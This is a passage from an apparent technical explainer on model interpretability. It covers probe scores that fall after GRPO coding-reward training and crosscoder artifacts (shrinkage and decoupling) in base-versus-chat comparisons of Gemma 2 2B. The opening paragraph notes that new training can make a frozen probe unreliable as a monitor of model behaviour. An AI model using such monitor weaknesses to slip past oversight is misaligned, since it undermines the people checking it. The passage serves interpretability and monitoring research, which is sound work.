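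Probe scores did decline in another set of measurements in the same paper, also from GRPO on a coding reward. A refitted probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.792, and the score of a frozen probe, fitted once on the base model, fell to 0.714. A frozen probe can fail because the information has weakened or because the model now encodes it differently. A new training stage can therefore make a frozen probe unreliable as a monitor even if the behaviour it is meant to detect has not changed.

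### Crosscoders and features that only seem new

A probe looks for a fact chosen in advance. A crosscoder instead learns a dictionary of features from the activations of two models, such as a base model and its chat version. For each text, it reconstructs both sets of activations:

base activations ≈ Σ f_j · b_j + constant

chat activations ≈ Σ f_j · c_j + constant

Feature j has the same strength f_j in both models but separate vectors, b_j and c_j. Training keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features are active in each text. If b_j has almost no length and c_j is long, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

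Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many such features are artifacts of the usual training loss. This loss includes a penalty proportional to f_j · (length of b_j + length of c_j), which causes two problems.

**Shrinkage** occurs when the penalty shortens a feature's vector, which can push a weak but real vector to zero. In a simplified case with f_j fixed at 1, the best length for a feature of true size a is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.4, a feature of size 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8, while the same feature at size 0.15 in the base model gets a length of zero.

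**Decoupling.** The crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two separate features, one for each model. If both vectors have length 1 and the strength is 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the shared feature and also 2 for the separate features combined, so it does not favor the shared version.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly chat-only feature best fits the base activations and how much best fits the chat activations. The base amount divided by the chat amount is near 0 for a chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, where decoupling shows up, and for the part it misses, where shrinkage shows up.

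They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch. This removes the direct pressure on vector lengths, and duplicate features take up some of the limited places. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the old method failed the check, while most of those from BatchTopK passed.

A causal test supported the correction. The researchers added chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific reduced the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. With the old method, ranking features by vector length did not identify the more important ones.

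Many of the corrected features are easy to interpret. Some respond to harmful requests, some to false statements by the user, and some to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to chat template tokens, which suggests that much of the chat behaviour depends on the template.

The method still can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an existing one that post-training made respond to different texts. The Gemma comparison also covers all of post-training at once. To study DPO alone, researchers would have to train a crosscoder on the checkpoints immediately before and after it.
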